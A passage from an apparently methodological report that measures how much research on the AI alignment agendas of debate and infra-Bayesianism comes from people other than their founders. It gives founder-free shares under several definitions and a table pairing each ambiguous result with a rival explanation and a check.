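The wider set of founders for debate adds Barnes, as well as Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, who developed the theory with Irving. Kenton and colleagues' paper then counts as a founder's paper. For infra-Bayesianism, the wider set adds Gelb and Pathak, who shares a laboratory with Kosoy. This doesn't change which papers count as founders' papers, because Gelb has no papers here and Pathak's only one already has Kosoy as an author.

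| Founder-free share | Debate, to 2025 | Debate, all years | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original founders, all papers | 79% | 50% to 88% | 33% |
| Original founders, no doubtful papers | 75% | 48% to 86% | 25% |
| Wider founders, all papers | 71% | 46% to 83% | 33% |
| Wider founders, no doubtful papers | 67% | 43% to 81% | 25% |

People other than the founders wrote a large part of the work on debate, at least 43% of these papers in every version. The missing names affect the result far more than the choice of founders or the doubtful papers, since they leave a gap of nearly 40 percentage points in every row.

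The conclusion that founders wrote most of the infra-Bayesian papers found on arXiv also holds, with one paper clearly by outsiders, but it is fragile in a different way. One more outside paper would raise the outside share from 25% to 40%, and the search could easily have missed a group that used the word "robust" and did not mention Kosoy.

The difference between the agendas would be hard to see in an expert list. The *Shallow review* lists six outputs each for debate and the learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism.

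### Reading the measures together

Some combinations of results are easy to misread. The last column below gives a check for each one that should distinguish its likely meaning from the main alternative.

| Result | Likely meaning | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many citations, few engaged papers | People know the idea but don't work on it | Outsiders use it under another name, or cite a forum post | Search full texts for other names and for forum addresses. Ask some of the citing authors whether they tried the method. |
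| Many institutions, short distances to the founders | The founders' students and colleagues have moved, or a fellowship has brought people together | Outsiders began on their own and wrote with the founders later | Compare the date of each group's first engaged paper with that of its first paper with a founder. Ask who proposed the research question. |
| High founder-free share, falling output | The founders have left, and others are finishing old projects | The work has a new name or has moved to another site, or recent papers are missing from the database | Count founder-free papers instead of their share, and search again under newer terms. Ask the authors whether they are still working on it. |
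| Separate groups that cite one another | The agenda can continue without its founders | The groups share a mentor or funder, or the citations are passing mentions | Read the citations and acknowledgements. Ask each group how it learned of the others' work. |

Debate up to 2025 fits the second row. A measurer could ask Michael or Khan where the idea for their experiments came from. If they chose the question themselves and had no guidance from Irving, Christiano or Amodei, their papers count as independent uptake despite the short distance. For infra-Bayesianism, the measurer could ask Rapoport, since a mentor who learned the theory from the forum posts would be stronger evidence of independent uptake than one who planned the project with Kosoy.

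Authors may remember their work as more independent than it was, and founders may remember giving more help than they did, so it is reasonable to ask both when the classification of a whole group depends on the answer.
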